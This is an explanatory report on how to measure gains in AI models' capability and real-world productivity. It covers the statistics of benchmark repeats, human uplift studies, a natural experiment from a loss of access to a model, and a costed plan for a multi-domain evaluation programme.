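Repeating the runs helps in some ways but not in others. Suppose the old and new models each have a 50% chance of success on 60 of the 200 tasks. On another 20, the new model always succeeds and the old one has a 50% chance. On the remaining 120, the two models always get the same result. With one run each, the new model would succeed where the old one fails on 25 tasks, on average, and the reverse would happen on 15. Of these 40 disagreements, 30 would come from tasks on which the models are equally good.

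| Design | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 3.1 points |
| 200 tasks, six runs each | 1.6 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs | 1.1 points |
| 1,200 tasks, one run each | 1.3 points |

Running each task six times removes most of the luck within that task. But no number of repeat runs can show whether the new model would also be better on 20 of another 200 tasks.

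Repeated runs help even less in measuring how good one model is. If a whole suite behaved like METR's tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model would always solve a third of the tasks, never solve another third, and have an even chance on the rest. Running 200 such tasks six times each instead of once would lower the standard error of the model's score only from 3.5 percentage points to 3.0, while running 1,200 different tasks once each would lower it to 1.4. But a run may cost a few dollars, while a good new task costs thousands, so two or three repeats are usually worth paying for.

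### When tasks grow too long to test

Tasks that take a team months may be good tests, but nobody can build hundreds of them. In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced its Challenges, benchmarks with one such task each. Success on one shows that a model can do something impressive, but not how often it would succeed on similar projects. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used only five tasks, one of them a competition to speed up the training of a small language model.

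Another approach is to randomly assign people to different models and measure how much they get done. Earlier experiments compared people with and without AI. METR's first study, from early 2025, found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer with AI tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the follow-up didn't give a reliable answer. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably left out many of those who benefited most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

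Comparing two models avoids the main problem, since everyone gets to use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of active work to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

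The result is promising but preliminary, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its full reports. It comes from only one task, so no interval around the 1.8 can include the variation between tasks, and the outcome measured, a script's running time, is unusually easy to measure. The ratio also depends on how the slower group's progress was spread over time. If the Opus 4.6 group had made nearly all its gains by the fifth hour and then got stuck, the faster group would have saved much less time in reaching almost the same result.

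Such experiments need quite a few people because individuals differ so much. For example, if people typically differ in speed by a factor of about 1.65, a measured speed-up of 1.8 would have a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.5 with 20 people per model, and about 1.2 to 2.8 with 10. Having each person do two tasks, one with each model in random order, would make the estimate more precise for the same reason that shared tasks do.

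A post on LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, proposes a regular programme of about 50 tasks that take a person with AI an hour on average. It estimates the cost at about $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as cybersecurity.

Programmes could link these experiments across years by including the previous year's best model in each year's experiment. If one year's speed-up is 1.8 and the next year's is 1.5, the total speed-up is 2.7. But the errors accumulate, so if each yearly ratio is uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the total after four years is uncertain by a factor of about 1.7.

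People also change what they work on when AI speeds up some tasks. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, the speed-up on new tasks and the gain in value. Suppose an analyst uses AI to make charts ten times as fast, and so makes ten times as many. The extra charts may be worth very little. A fixed task can measure only how much faster people get at that task.

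### Evidence from ordinary use

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used a 19-day loss of access to Fable 5 to study real projects. A US export control directive cut off all access on June 12, 2026, three days after the model came out. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. The same people were therefore working with a weaker model for reasons unrelated to their work.

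Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and measured the share of their pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that were merged into the project within seven days. Hua compared changes in this share with changes among 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, which removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3).

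Ordinary upgrades gave a similar result. When developers switched to a new Claude model, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2) on average across five upgrades. They merged 2.4% more pull requests a week (−4.9% to 10.2%) than developers who didn't switch. If an upgrade had nearly doubled people's output within a week, the increase would very likely have shown up in these data.

Merge rates are a weak measure of a model's quality. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, 95% were merged by the people who wrote them, usually without anyone else's approval. The Fable 5 users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged before the model came out, so there was little room for improvement. They also used it for only 27% of their pull requests after access returned, which dilutes any effect. The data don't show how much each change was worth or how long it took, so they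 would look the same if someone finished the same work in half the time.

The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that higher benchmark scores quickly lead to more merged code, but it doesn't show that better models save no time. METR's pilot measured time on one task, and its participants compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.8. A tracking programme could improve on both studies by following consenting teams for years and recording hours worked, whether another person accepted the work, and later repairs. Changes in the tasks people delegate would still affect the results, as they do in OpenAI's internal data.

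METR examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff to see whether they could provide an upper limit on productivity gains. Transcripts are easy to collect, but estimating time saved from them requires guessing how long the work would have taken without AI and whether anyone would have done it.

### An example plan

A small programme could start with 120 private tasks, 30 in each of four domains: software, data analysis, legal and financial documents, and long writing and editing projects. In each domain, 12 tasks would take a person about an hour, 12 about a day and 6 about a week. Half the tasks of each length would have automatic checks, and experts would judge whether the work on the other half was good enough to use.

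Every year, the programme would test three new models in both a fixed harness and the best available one. It would also rerun the previous year's best model and the same open-weight model every year, both in the fixed harness only. Each of these eight combinations of model and harness would try the automatically checked tasks three times and the expert-graded ones once, for a total of 1,920 runs.

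The costs below assume $100 an hour for people's time, an average of $25 a run, and 40 hours to build a task, which is about what Cognition's contributors spent on each task in FrontierCode. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 a task on Artificial Analysis' index. Runs would cost less with cheaper models but could cost much more on week-long tasks.

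| Work | Amount | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Once, at the start** | | |
| Build 120 tasks | 4,800 hours | $480,000 |
| Time people on the shorter tasks and 8 of the 24 week-long ones | 1,552 hours | $155,000 |
| **Every year** | | |
| Run the models | 1,920 runs | $48,000 |
| Set up harnesses, repair tasks and review runs | 800 hours | $80,000 |
| Grade 480 new answers and 60 old ones, with two experts for each | 1,080 hours | $108,000 |
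| Build and time 24 replacement tasks | about 1,270 hours | $127,000 |
| Compare 40 people on two eight-hour tasks, one with an old model and one with a new one | 640 hours | $64,000 |
| **Yearly total** | | **$427,000** |

The model runs make up only about a ninth of the yearly cost. Most of the money pays people to build tasks, check them and grade the results.

If chance affects scores as much as in the 200-task example, a change would have to exceed about 13 points in one domain, or about 7 points in the overall average, to be distinguishable from random variation. That is precise enough to detect gains as large as the past year's on the Remote Labor Index, but far too imprecise to detect a slight decline in writing, which would still take hundreds or thousands of blind comparisons. Halving the margins would take about four times as many tasks.

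The week-long software tasks will also become easy soon. If models now solve half of them and their horizon grows tenfold over the next year, METR's formula with a steepness of 0.7 predicts that they will then solve 83%. Most replacement software tasks should therefore be longer. As longer tasks become too expensive to build, the experiment with people will become more important. If the programme has to save money, it should test fewer new models before it cuts the reruns of old ones, because the reruns make results comparable across years.
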